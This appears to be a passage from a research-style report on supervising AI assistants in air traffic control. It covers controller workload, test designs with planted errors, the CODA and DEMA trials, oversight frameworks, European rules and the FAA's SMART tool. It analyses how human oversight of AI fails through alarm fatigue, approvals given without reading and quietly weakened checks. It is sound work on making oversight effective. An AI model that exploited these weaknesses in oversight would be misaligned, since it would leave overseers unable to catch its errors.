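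However, training can't teach controllers about a particular day's traffic. A well-trained controller who hasn't followed a flight still has to learn where it is going and what the assistant has arranged for it. Training therefore works best when controllers also stay somewhat involved during the shift, or when the tasks need little background knowledge.

### When the price is worth paying

These remedies usually take more time than they save. In the earlier example, delegating a routine task saved 3 seconds. Suppose a controller has thirty such tasks an hour and does ten of them by hand to stay in practice, which adds 30 seconds of work an hour. If the assistant fails once in 100 hours and the practice makes recovery 12 seconds faster, the controller saves 12 seconds over those 100 hours but does 3,000 seconds of extra work.

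The price makes sense only if a late or poor takeover could do serious harm. The designer needs to compare two times:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until harm

If this holds by a comfortable margin for an operator who hasn't been following the task, the designer can accept the loss of awareness and keep the full saving. Most transponder code changes pass this test, because the controller can start again from the beginning and a short delay does little harm.

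The result changes when many tasks return to the controller at once. Suppose an assistant that keeps ten flights apart suddenly stops, and the controller needs 6 seconds to understand each one. The controller will not reach the last flight for 54 seconds, even if they take no action on the first nine. If they have less than a minute to act, already knowing some of the flights could prevent an accident. Readiness therefore matters more for Maastricht's plan to automate whole flights than for CODA's routine tasks.

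The designer can also increase the time before a failure causes harm. An assistant could leave each job in a state that is safe for several minutes, just as the Swedish tower assistant can put an aircraft into a holding pattern. Then the controller doesn't have to stay ready to take over immediately. This helps when the software can't finish a task, but if it crashes suddenly, it may not be able to reach the safe state.

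Where controllers need to stay ready to take work back, quiet periods are the best time to practise. They can then easily spare thirty seconds for manual work, which may also reduce monotony. An adaptive assistant that withdraws in light traffic already provides this practice, but only in easy conditions, so controllers also need simulator training for takeovers in heavy traffic.

Some tasks will not be worth delegating. If the controller has to spend an extra 4 seconds following a task to be able to take it back safely, and delegating it saves only 3, the controller should keep the task.

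## Testing whether supervision has become a second job

A designer may guess that a controller will need 4 extra seconds to follow a delegated task, but someone has to watch controllers work with the assistant to find out whether it takes 1 second or 10. Checking that the traffic stayed safe isn't enough, because experts can often keep aircraft apart by working harder when an assistant makes the job more difficult. Veyrié and colleagues also warn against judging how well a controller and an assistant work together by task performance alone, and recommend also measuring the controller's state and how the two coordinate.

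### Which arrangements to compare

The test needs at least three arrangements: no assistant, a fixed assistant that always does the same share of the work, and the adaptive assistant. Comparing the adaptive assistant with no assistant shows whether it helps overall, and comparing it with the fixed one shows whether changing the division of work is worth the extra notices and surprises. The fixed assistant should take over about as many tasks in total as the adaptive one, because otherwise any difference between them could come from the amount of help.

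JARVIS, another SESAR project, also compared three arrangements. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight en-route controllers with more than ten years' experience worked with a conflict-detection tool alone, with the tool plus advice from an AI trained on controllers' decisions, and with the tool plus advice based on expert judgement. By comparing the two kinds of advice, researchers can separate the effect of the AI from the effect of getting any advice.

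A fourth arrangement would isolate the work that supervision adds. A second controller does the tasks the assistant would have taken and is fully responsible for them, so the participant can ignore them. The ratings below are made up.

| Arrangement | Average workload rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| The controller does everything | 60 |
| The assistant does some tasks and the controller supervises | 57 |
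| A second controller does the same tasks and answers for them | 42 |

Removing the tasks lowers workload by 18 points, but handing them to the assistant lowers it by only 3. Working with the assistant therefore adds back 15 points, some of which a better display or fewer notices could remove. A last rating of 56 would instead mean that the tasks were hardly any work to begin with and that the designer should look for other tasks to delegate.

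The whole test could run as follows:

1. Choose traffic with quiet and busy periods, and make equivalent versions by rotating the map and changing the call signs.
2. Decide in advance how large a change in each measure would matter.
3. Train the controllers until their results stop improving.
4. Have every controller work in every arrangement, and vary the order between controllers.
5. Plant a few errors in the assistant's work. Tell the controllers that it can fail, but not when.
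6. Analyse the busy minutes separately from the rest.
7. Repeat the test some weeks later, when the assistant is no longer new.

Three arrangements have six possible orders, so a study with 12 or 18 controllers could use each order equally often. The busy minutes need separate analysis because an adaptive assistant does most of its work then. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, the delay in spotting conflicts appeared only in heavy traffic.

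### What each measure misses

| Measure | How to take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Primary-task performance | Count conflicts, alerts and delays; have experts rate the control work | Extra effort that keeps the results good |
| Gaze | Time the looks at the assistant and the gaps between looks at each aircraft | Looking without taking anything in; thinking about the assistant while looking elsewhere |
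| Workload | Ask for ratings every few minutes, add a second task or record bodily signals | What the effort went into |
| Situation awareness | Pause the simulation and ask what is happening and what will happen next | Anything the questions don't cover |
| Interventions | Log approvals, vetoes and reclaims | Whether someone who did nothing agreed or never saw the notice |
| Planted errors | Count the errors the controller catches, and time each catch | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant |

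Losses of separation are too rare in a short simulation to be used to compare arrangements, so researchers have to look at how well people control the traffic. Two controllers may both keep every pair of aircraft five miles apart, one by planning early and the other with last-minute turns. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) argues that good controlling practice is hard to turn into numbers, and describes having people assess AI agents instead, within a framework based on the basic course for human controllers. Assessors could judge a controller working with an assistant in a similar way. They should watch a replay without the assistant's marks, so that they don't know which arrangement they are rating.

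An eye tracker can easily measure how much controllers look at the assistant when it has its own screen. If the assistant instead marks the aircraft labels, the tracker can't distinguish checking the assistant from ordinary scanning. Researchers can still compare how long controllers look at the same labels with and without the assistant.

What controllers stop looking at also matters. Suppose a controller spends 10% of their viewing time on the assistant's panel. If the longest gap between looks at any aircraft stays at 50 seconds, the controller probably had that time to spare. If the gap grows to 90 seconds, that time is coming out of the traffic scan.

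Workload ratings given only at the end of a run can hide five minutes of high workload in the middle. Researchers also need a workload measure that doesn't control the assistant, to avoid the circular evidence of the brain-signal experiments.

Questions about situation awareness should cover both the controller's own flights and the delegated ones, and the two groups should be scored separately. A controller who knew one group very well and the other hardly at all could still get a middling average. Controllers' ratings of their own awareness can't replace these questions, because people don't know what they have failed to notice.

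The number of vetoes, like the approval rates for coding agents, means little until researchers know which takeovers were wrong.

### Planting errors

The most informative automation errors are those that look like correct operation. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (2026) describes an en-route simulation in which 20 controllers at ENAC worked through three eight-minute phases of dense traffic. They had extra automation in the first phase, ordinary tools in the second, and the extra automation again in the third, this time with faults. For example, the conflict solver marked aircraft as being managed but left the conflict unsolved.

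Every controller faced the same faults, so nobody had an easier set. But they all went through the phases in the same order, so fatigue or practice could explain part of any change in the last phase. The performance index combined ratings by the controllers and an expert with reaction times to a pop-up question, so it didn't measure how many faults the controllers caught.

For an assistant that handles routine tasks, researchers could plant errors such as a valid transponder code assigned to the wrong flight, or a transfer marked as complete although nobody told the pilot to change frequency. They should count an error as caught only if the controller catches it while there is still time to prevent the harm. The test should also include some correct but unusual actions, because a controller who vetoes everything would catch every error.

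People who find a planted error every five minutes will watch the assistant more closely than they would in normal work. They will catch more errors but put more effort into checking, so the test will make the assistant look safer and more tiring to supervise than it is. Some runs should therefore have no planted errors.

### The pattern that reveals a second job

No single measure can show that supervision has become a parallel monitoring task. The next table compares runs with and without the assistant.

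| Gaze on the assistant | Gaps in the traffic scan | Workload | Planted errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Longer | Same or higher | Mostly caught | Supervision works, but as a second job |
| High | Longer | Same or higher | Often missed | Supervision is a second job and doesn't work |
| Low | No longer | Lower | Often missed | The controller has largely stopped supervising |
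| Low | No longer | Lower | Mostly caught | Supervision fits into the normal scan |

Without planted errors, a controller who supervises efficiently looks the same as one who has stopped supervising.

Researchers can check the diagnosis by changing the number of delegated tasks while keeping the controller's own work the same. If the gaps in the traffic scan grow when the assistant handles ten tasks instead of five, the extra load must come from the delegated tasks.

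Workload can also stay the same because controllers spend the effort they save on better routes or earlier solutions for their own flights. In that case, the quality of their control should improve, and they should still spend little time looking at the assistant.

### CODA's simulation in Madrid

CODA held its final simulation from 17 to 21 March 2025 at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, on the premises of CRIDA, a Spanish air traffic research centre. Bonelli reports that four controllers took part, recruited through IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. They handled realistic traffic and spoke by radio to people playing pilots.

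Traffic followed three patterns. In the first, it built up gradually. In the second, it fell after a period of high demand, so the team could see how controllers recovered. The third had two sharp peaks with medium traffic between them.

The team tested a simpler system than the one in CODA's design papers. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains that the assistant offered to take over whole flights between 5 and 2 minutes before they entered the sector. Before the run, the team used software to select these flights. It used a simplified rule to decide when the help should start. The low autonomy setting required approval, and the high setting assigned flights automatically. A yellow circle on the radar marked the AI's flights.

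The "AI" was another controller at a second console, who saw a copy of the assistant's screen and handled the delegated flights. Researchers use this method, called a Wizard of Oz test, to study how people work with a system before anyone has built it.

CODA also had no live connection to the simulator, because extracting data during a run made the simulator unstable. Instead, someone entered the controller's actions in a tablet app. A headset with eight electrodes measured brain activity, and a second device measured heart activity and skin conductance. Once a minute, the software used these signals to rate workload, stress and fatigue as low, medium or high, and vigilance as low or high.

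| What the team looked at | Result reported by Bonelli |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Safety | Maintained in normal conditions, with fewer conflicts at peak traffic |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Cost efficiency and number of flights handled | No measurable change |
| Predictions of workload and fatigue | Reasonably close to expectations |
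| Predictions of stress and vigilance | Less accurate, and slow to change |

The controllers also found the way CODA allocated flights logical and efficient. They thought the display was fairly helpful but could be better.

Bonelli gives two explanations for the workload result: the learning curve and the need to monitor the AI's aircraft. Giving the controllers several more weeks of practice with CODA would separate them, because any effort due to learning should fade while the effort of monitoring would remain.

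The results fit the idea that monitoring used up the effort that delegation saved. Better vigilance also fits this idea, since people with more to watch may stay more alert. But the controllers could also have spent the saved effort on their own flights, which would explain why they had fewer conflicts at peak traffic. Gaze data and planted errors would help decide between these explanations, but the platform description lists no eye tracker and Bonelli reports no planted errors. The improvement in situation awareness is also hard to interpret because CODA's evaluation measured it with questionnaires.

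The Wizard of Oz set-up limits how far the workload result applies to a real assistant. A human controller probably makes different mistakes from software, and participants who knew that a colleague was handling the flights may have checked them less. Monitoring whole flights is also much more work than monitoring transponder codes. The simulation is therefore more relevant to plans like Maastricht's, in which automation handles complete flights, than to CODA's idea of delegating routine tasks.

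Bonelli expects CODA to increase the number of flights a controller can handle, although the simulation showed no such effect. An increase would be hard to show in a simulation where the researchers fix the number of flights in advance. To measure capacity, they would have to test controllers with and without the assistant, adding flights each time until the controllers could no longer cope. Veyrié and colleagues call the simulation results preliminary and do not claim to have shown a gain in capacity.

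### Did workload improve?

CODA (2025) reported "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue" in a July 2025 news item that summarised a concept workshop, a smaller simulation and the final simulation together. The workload result Bonelli presented in December seems to contradict this, but it concerns only the final simulation. CODA announced the conference paper as an in-depth analysis of that simulation.

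Bonelli's account is also the later one. CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) announced in November that the project had submitted its final research report for the second time, and Bonelli's account came after that submission. This section therefore uses the finding that mental workload did not change significantly in the final simulation. The July wording may refer to the smaller simulation, or to a drop in workload that was too small to be significant.

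The expected result in CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) was only that workload, fatigue and stress would be "at least maintained", so an assistant that saved the controller no effort could pass. A designer who wants to free the controller's attention should set a minimum saving in effort before the test. The plan's expected evidence of CODA's benefits was only qualitative, and its target was a stage of development at which a team has formulated a concept but not proved that it works.

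### A Swedish assistant with two points of contact

*Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management* (Lundberg, Klang and colleagues, 2025) describes an even smaller trial. In a one-day workshop, two controllers tried two versions of an assistant called DEMA in a simulator while other experts watched and commented. Both versions took a default action if the controller did not respond before a timer ran out.

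In the first version, DEMA contacted the controller from a neighbouring sector to agree on a route close to the border. The participants thought this could work, but the display showed them too much detail about traffic that wasn't theirs.

In the second version, DEMA asked to take over a flight and resolve its conflicts with three other aircraft. The participants saw little value in this because any of the other pilots could ask for a new route and upset the plan, and they didn't know how DEMA would react. They wanted to know that and what DEMA took into account, but the display highlighted details of the conflict that a controller working the sector would already know. They also worried about losing their skills if DEMA handled most situations and returned only the difficult ones.

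The group then designed a third version around a flight from Norway to Poland. A restricted area blocks the direct route at first, and it may be 30 minutes before the aircraft can turn. Without DEMA, the controller has to keep testing the direct route with an existing tool. With DEMA, the controller sets up monitoring once and gets an alert when the route no longer crosses a restricted area. The controller then needs about 10 seconds to check for conflicts with other traffic. The participants trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts.

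Suppose each test of the route takes 5 seconds and the controller repeats it every 2 minutes for half an hour, for a total of 15 tests and 75 seconds of work. If giving DEMA the instruction takes 5 seconds, the controller spends 15 seconds in total and saves a minute. This delegation is much more worthwhile than most of those in earlier examples, because the assistant takes over the monitoring and the controller has no reason to look until it reports back.

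Controllers might keep testing the route anyway. The trial can't show whether they would, because Lundberg and colleagues did not measure workload, gaze or error detection. In a follow-up, the simulator could log every use of the route tool between the instruction and the report, without an eye tracker. Researchers could also plant an error by having DEMA give no report when the route opens. The aircraft would fly a longer route than necessary, which wastes fuel but is not in itself dangerous.

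### What four controllers can establish

A test with four controllers is enough to find out that a system can run, that people understand the basic idea and that parts of it annoy them. If a problem affects three controllers in ten, there is a 76% chance that at least one of the four will run into it (1 − 0.7⁴). If it affects one in twenty, the chance is 19%.

A small trial can also rule out a bad design. If all four controllers miss the same planted error, we can be 95% confident that at least 47% of similar controllers would miss it (0.05^¼ = 0.47), assuming the four are a random sample, which volunteers rarely are. But if all four catch the error, as many as 53% of similar controllers could still miss it.

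Average effects are harder to establish. Suppose each controller rates workload from 0 to 100 with and without the assistant, and the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 10 points across controllers.

| Controllers | 95% confidence interval around the average difference |
|---|---|
| 4 | ±16 points |
| 12 | ±6 points |
| 24 | ±4 points |

If four controllers rated their workload 8 points lower on average with the assistant, the true effect could be anything from a 24-point fall to an 8-point rise. Researchers would report no significant change, even though the assistant might be very helpful. CODA's workload result could also hide a real decrease or increase in workload. More runs with the same four people would make each person's average more reliable, but would not show how other controllers differ from them.

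The reported improvements in vigilance, situation awareness and conflicts call for the same caution. Bonelli's presentation gives no figures for them, so readers cannot judge how large or consistent they were. With four people, the result would not be significant at the 5% level on a two-sided sign test even if everyone improved, because the chance of four changes in the same direction is 12.5% if the assistant has no effect (2 × 0.5⁴). At least six people would have to change in the same direction for a significant result.

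### How many planted errors are enough

Showing that controllers rarely miss an error takes far more data than comparing workload. Suppose they catch every planted error in a test. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all n errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, researchers need enough errors for a perfect result to have less than a 5% chance at a miss rate of 1%:

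0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That takes 299 planted errors with none missed.

| Planted errors, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss raises the number of errors needed for the test from 299 to 473. Even good controllers would usually fail the 299-error test. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, they would have only a 22% chance of catching every error.

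Planting this many errors at a realistic rate takes a long time. An assistant that handles thirty tasks an hour and gets one in twenty wrong makes 1.5 errors an hour, so 299 errors would take about 200 hours of simulation. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, they would take about 1,000 hours. Researchers could plant errors more often, but the controllers would start to expect them.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, but repeated trials with the same person are not. If four controllers face 75 errors each, one careful person can supply a quarter of the successes. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of errors per controller and r is the correlation between results from the same controller. With r = 0.1, the 300 errors count as only about 36 independent ones (300 ÷ 8.4), so even if the controllers caught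 every error, the test would only show that the miss rate is below about 8%. With the same correlation, testing thirty controllers on ten errors each would lower that limit to about 2%.

The first error a controller meets may matter most, because it comes before they have any reason to doubt the assistant. Each controller can have only one first error, so showing that controllers miss no more than 1% of first errors would take 299 controllers who all caught theirs. A software company can run a test that large, as Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers showed, but few control centres could spare that many people.

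A limit on misses should also take into account the assistant's own error rate. If the assistant gets one task in a thousand wrong and the controller misses 1% of those errors, one task in 100,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the controller misses half of them, it is one in 2,000. That may be good enough if the error only delays a reminder, and a test with 20 or 30 planted errors could show whether supervision works at all. If one uncaught error could make two aircraft collide, no simulation of practical size can show that the controller will catch it.

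## Moving part of the oversight away from the operator

No practical test can prove that a controller will catch a rare, dangerous error, so a designer needs other people or software to catch it too. Some of these outside checks can also replace checks the controller does now, but they free up attention only if their results don't reach the controller as alarms.

### Which checks have to stay

A check has to stay with the operator if it depends on something only the operator knows. In the earlier example, only the controller had heard flight 417's pilot report an electrical problem, so only the controller knew that changing the flight's transponder code was no longer routine. But the controller doesn't need to check that the new code is the one reserved for flight 417, because software can compare the two codes faster and more reliably.

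Moving oversight to someone else also adds delay, because that person has to tell the operator about a problem before the operator can act on it. Suppose a supervisor takes 60 seconds to notice an alert and 20 to phone the controller, who needs another 15 to understand and act. The total of 95 seconds is fine for a late transfer with five minutes to spare, but too long for an aircraft that will reach an occupied level in one minute.

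The delays in this table are rough.

| Check | What it catches | How late | Work it sends back to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator, at the moment of action | Actions that don't fit the traffic, the radio exchange or the operator's plan | Before the commit point | All the checking |
| Limits set before use | Actions the designer has ruled out | No delay | Tasks the assistant refuses |
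| Automatic conformance check | Actions that don't match a rule or record | Seconds | Alarms, many of them false |
| Alert to a supervisor | Overload, drowsiness, or one fault in several sectors | Minutes | Phone calls, or a handover if the supervisor splits the sector |
| Log review | Patterns in many small errors | Days or weeks | Questions about past cases, and new procedures |
| Periodic audit | Checks that nobody is carrying out | Months | Paperwork and training |

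Limits set before use, such as CODA's ban on separation clearances, stop an error without anyone having to notice it. However, the assistant is likely to refuse more tasks when traffic is difficult. Refusing three of thirty tasks in a quiet hour would return 36 seconds of manual work to the controller, while refusing nine of thirty in a busy hour would return 108 seconds.

Like the displays discussed earlier, a conformance check can miss an error if it relies on the same faulty data as the assistant.

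Log review can reveal faults that no single controller would recognise. If the assistant handles thirty tasks an hour and makes one error in a thousand, a controller sees an error about every 33 hours and may take each one for a fluke. If twenty sectors use the assistant for 16 hours a day, their logs cover 9,600 tasks and about ten errors daily. A reviewer who compares the logs with what should have happened could see within days if most errors involved flights from one airport.

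### What the alarms cost

The rates in this example are made up. Software checks each of the assistant's tasks once. It raises an alarm for 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The controller needs 10 seconds to look into each alarm.

| The assistant's error rate | Real alarms per 1,000 tasks | False alarms per 1,000 tasks | Share of alarms that are false | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
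| 1 in 20 | 45 | 47.5 | 51% | 0.9 s |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 49.5 | 85% | 0.6 s |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 50 | 98% | 0.5 s |

In the earlier example, the controller spent 4 seconds checking each 12-second task, and one task in twenty went wrong. Responding to alarms instead would take 0.9 seconds per task, so the time saved by delegating would rise from 3 seconds to about 6, provided the errors that the alarms miss take no longer to correct than the others. The false-alarm rate could reach 37% before responding to alarms took as long as checking every task by hand.

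This saves a lot of time, but the controller may stop believing the alarms. As the assistant improves, real alarms become rarer but false ones don't. When it makes one error in a thousand tasks, there are about 55 false alarms for each real one. At thirty tasks an hour, a false alarm comes every 40 minutes and a real one every 37 hours. The controller then has good reason to dismiss the next alarm unread, much as users of coding agents approve almost every request. If controllers dismiss half the alarms unread, the check catches 45% of the errors instead of 90%.

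At that error rate, at least half the alarms would be real only if the software raised a false alarm on no more than about one correct task in 1,100. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the check less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors.

A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret unless the designer defines what counts as one check. Software that compares ten flights with their clearances every 5 seconds makes 7,200 checks an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% per check would produce 360 alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Many of these would concern the same flight, and the software could combine them, but the rate would still have to be far lower than for a check made once per task.

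Sending the alarms to a supervisor may not help much. With twenty sectors and one error in a thousand, the supervisor gets about 30 alarms an hour, and someone who hasn't followed the traffic might need 30 seconds for each. Suppose the supervisor also has to ask the controller about one alarm in four, and each call takes 20 seconds. Each controller then still spends about 8 seconds an hour on alarms, compared with 15 if the alarms came directly to them. The supervisor would spend 15 minutes an hour to save twenty controllers a total of about two and a half minutes. That could still be worthwhile if the alarms would have interrupted more important work.

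### Oversight as part of controlling traffic

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for dividing up oversight. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law. It separates the work done with an AI system from the oversight of that work, and divides the oversight into three layers.

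In the real-time layer, people correct or stop individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they look for trends and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts. One person can work in several layers, and people in one layer can pass a problem to another layer.

The framework also sets conditions for oversight to work, which cover the operator's capacity as well as their authority. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also be able to intervene, and intervening must be feasible, which depends partly on how often it is needed and how much effort it takes.

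Some of the co-authors applied the framework to air traffic control, assigning real-time oversight to controllers and their supervisors. Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers handle the systemic layer, reviewing trends weekly or monthly. Compliance officers and auditors handle the third layer.

Gaube and colleagues describe real-time oversight as "woven into the ongoing work of controlling" rather than as a separate check. A controller oversees the AI by using its predictions and deciding whether to accept its recommendations. If that works, supervision doesn't become a second monitoring task. But they count every decision to accept or override a suggestion as oversight, which would include approving one without reading it. Their general definition is stricter, since the test is whether oversight reduces harm.

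They name two ways in which real-time oversight of air traffic can fail: unclear responsibility between the controller and the supervisor, and the controller's heavy workload. The two can combine. For example, a dashboard shows that a sector is overloaded, but the supervisor waits for the controller to ask for help. The controller, too busy to ask, assumes the supervisor has seen the dashboard and will split the sector.

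Gaube and colleagues also recognise that warning tools create work, because controllers have to understand why an alert appeared and whether it is genuine. They give no false-alarm rates, but they list alert fatigue among the risks that people in the systemic layer should assess. Those people can adjust the alarms but don't have to respond to them, so they need to know how often controllers dismiss alarms and how often they are right to do so.

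The air traffic case is an illustration and includes no measurements from a control room. Its claim that infeasible oversight is "almost unheard of" in air traffic control is also too optimistic. The example that follows is a complete system failure, for which many organisations have a basic backup. Oversight can also fail while every system is running, as when controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment missed most conflicts in heavy traffic.

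### What European rules ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 AI assists a person, Level 2 AI works with a person as a team, and Level 3 AI acts with much less human involvement. In its 2024 concept paper on AI, EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration.

| | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The AI helps the user reach the user's own goal | The user and the AI work towards a shared goal |
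| Division of tasks | Follows a pattern set in advance | Can change as they work |
| Understanding of the situation | Need not be shared | Shared, so communication is essential |
| The user's authority | Full | Partial |

An adaptive assistant like CODA falls between cooperation and collaboration. It changes the division of tasks during the work, as in collaboration, but it follows a written policy and leaves the final say to the controller, as in cooperation. A designer could therefore argue that this is cooperation, even though the controller has to keep up with the changes during the shift.

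In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, which cover Levels 1 and 2. EASA planned a second proposal to adapt them to particular areas of aviation. Research teams have to turn EASA's guidance into design decisions. In *HUCAN*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues compare the guidance for these two levels with the handbook for SESAR projects and suggest how to fill the gaps. They want teams to consider certification from the start of design, because a problem found late can force an expensive redesign.

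Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI in general, requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using a high-risk system to give their overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

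These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Neither date determines when a controller's assistant must comply, because the Act affects aviation mainly by requiring the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing aviation rules.

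Article 14 requires more than a right to intervene, because a person who can't understand a system or notice its errors can't oversee it effectively. But it sets no limit on how many actions one person may oversee and no minimum time for a veto. The busy controller in the earlier example could have a working override button but only 5 seconds to use it, which is too short. A regulator could object that such oversight isn't effective, but would need evidence of how long controllers take to respond.

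EASA's guidance comes closer to addressing the operator's capacity. Lanzi and colleagues list human-AI teaming, explanations for the user and error management among its themes. The designer must still decide how much checking is too much. Gaube and colleagues also warn that oversight requirements are difficult to turn into testable criteria. Response times in heavy traffic and the share of planted errors that controllers catch would be reasonable first measures.

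### An American tool for traffic managers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has placed its new AI tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), well away from the controller. It launched SMART around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026. The FAA press release *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* describes a platform that combines 200 data streams to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights.

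The FAA also says that SMART can identify "potential conflicts before they occur" (Graham, 2026, *DC-area airports first to deploy AI tool for airspace management*). This probably refers to too many flights competing for the same airspace, rather than two aircraft about to come too close, because the program is meant to find conflicts weeks ahead (Daleo, 2026, *FAA’s Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). The first rollout concentrated on same-day delays.

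*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART's advice passes through several people before it affects a flight. FAA specialists in Washington analyse the data and send scheduling recommendations to the national command centre in Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

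SMART is not an adaptive assistant in the sense used here, because it takes no tasks from the controller. The FAA says SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. People can review its advice away from the radar screen because the plans concern later traffic. But if the specialists, the command centre and the local managers all rely on SMART's forecast, their reviews are only partly independent, and a wrong staffing figure could get past all of them.

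In September, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that AI would give controllers information and called its introduction "a slow roll into the airspace", according to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*. Lawmakers asked in October about a planned 90-day evaluation. On 10 November, 50 days after SMART's launch, the FAA announced that it was extending the system to all 22 en-route centres. An evaluation that began at the launch would have had 40 days left.

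The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by then, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is between three and four flights a day. These figures measure efficiency and don't show how the new routes affected controllers' workload or how often the advice was wrong.

The controllers' union told Daleo that it had not helped design, test or introduce SMART. Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). Twenty-four House Democrats wrote on 24 November that they had received no substantive information proving that the FAA had properly validated the system before expanding it. They also asked what would keep traffic moving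 if the software failed (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

In their letter, the lawmakers also mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA attributes the stop to a telecommunications failure and has ruled out SMART as a contributor. The lawmakers' complaint is about missing evidence, so it doesn't show that SMART is unsafe.

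### Responsibility without control

A tool can change a controller's work without ever sending the controller a notice. If managers approve a new plan that puts eight more flights into a sector, the controller has to keep those flights apart. If each flight needs a 1.5-second look once a minute, the normal scan takes another 20% of the controller's visual attention.

Controllers have always handled traffic that other people sent them, and supervisors can split an overloaded sector. Holding a controller responsible for an automatic check that someone else controls is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer sees that controllers are dismissing most alarms and makes the check less sensitive. False alarms fall from 50 to 10 per 1,000 tasks, but the check now catches 60% of errors instead of 90%. A wrong transponder code gets through. The log shows that the assistant displayed a notice for 15 seconds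 and that the controller didn't veto the code.

On that record, the controller missed the last chance to prevent the error, but they may have relied on the check without knowing that it had become less sensitive. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations can make individual overseers scapegoats for failures. They cite M. C. Elish, who in 2019 called this position a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the damage in a crash.

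Sharing responsibility for separation among the controller, the supervisor and the engineer could make matters worse, because each might leave a problem to the others. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring arrangement with two official overseers. There are good reasons for one person to be responsible for keeping a given pair of aircraft apart.

Whoever sets the alarm threshold should be responsible for the errors the check misses and for telling controllers when the threshold changes. Whoever chooses the length of the veto window should be responsible for windows that close before a busy controller can respond. The controller should be responsible for errors they could have noticed and had time to stop.

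Investigators could apply this rule using the logs that air traffic control centres already keep of controllers' actions and voice communications. If the controller was on the radio for 12 of the 15 seconds, the missing veto is very weak evidence about their judgement.

Designers need to settle these responsibilities before an accident. Lanzi and colleagues list accountability, responsibility and liability among the areas teams should assess, and recommend working through scenarios that could lead to a dispute. But their method for analysing responsibility starts only at the fourth of nine stages of technical development, by which time a team may already have decided who sets the thresholds and who receives the alarms.
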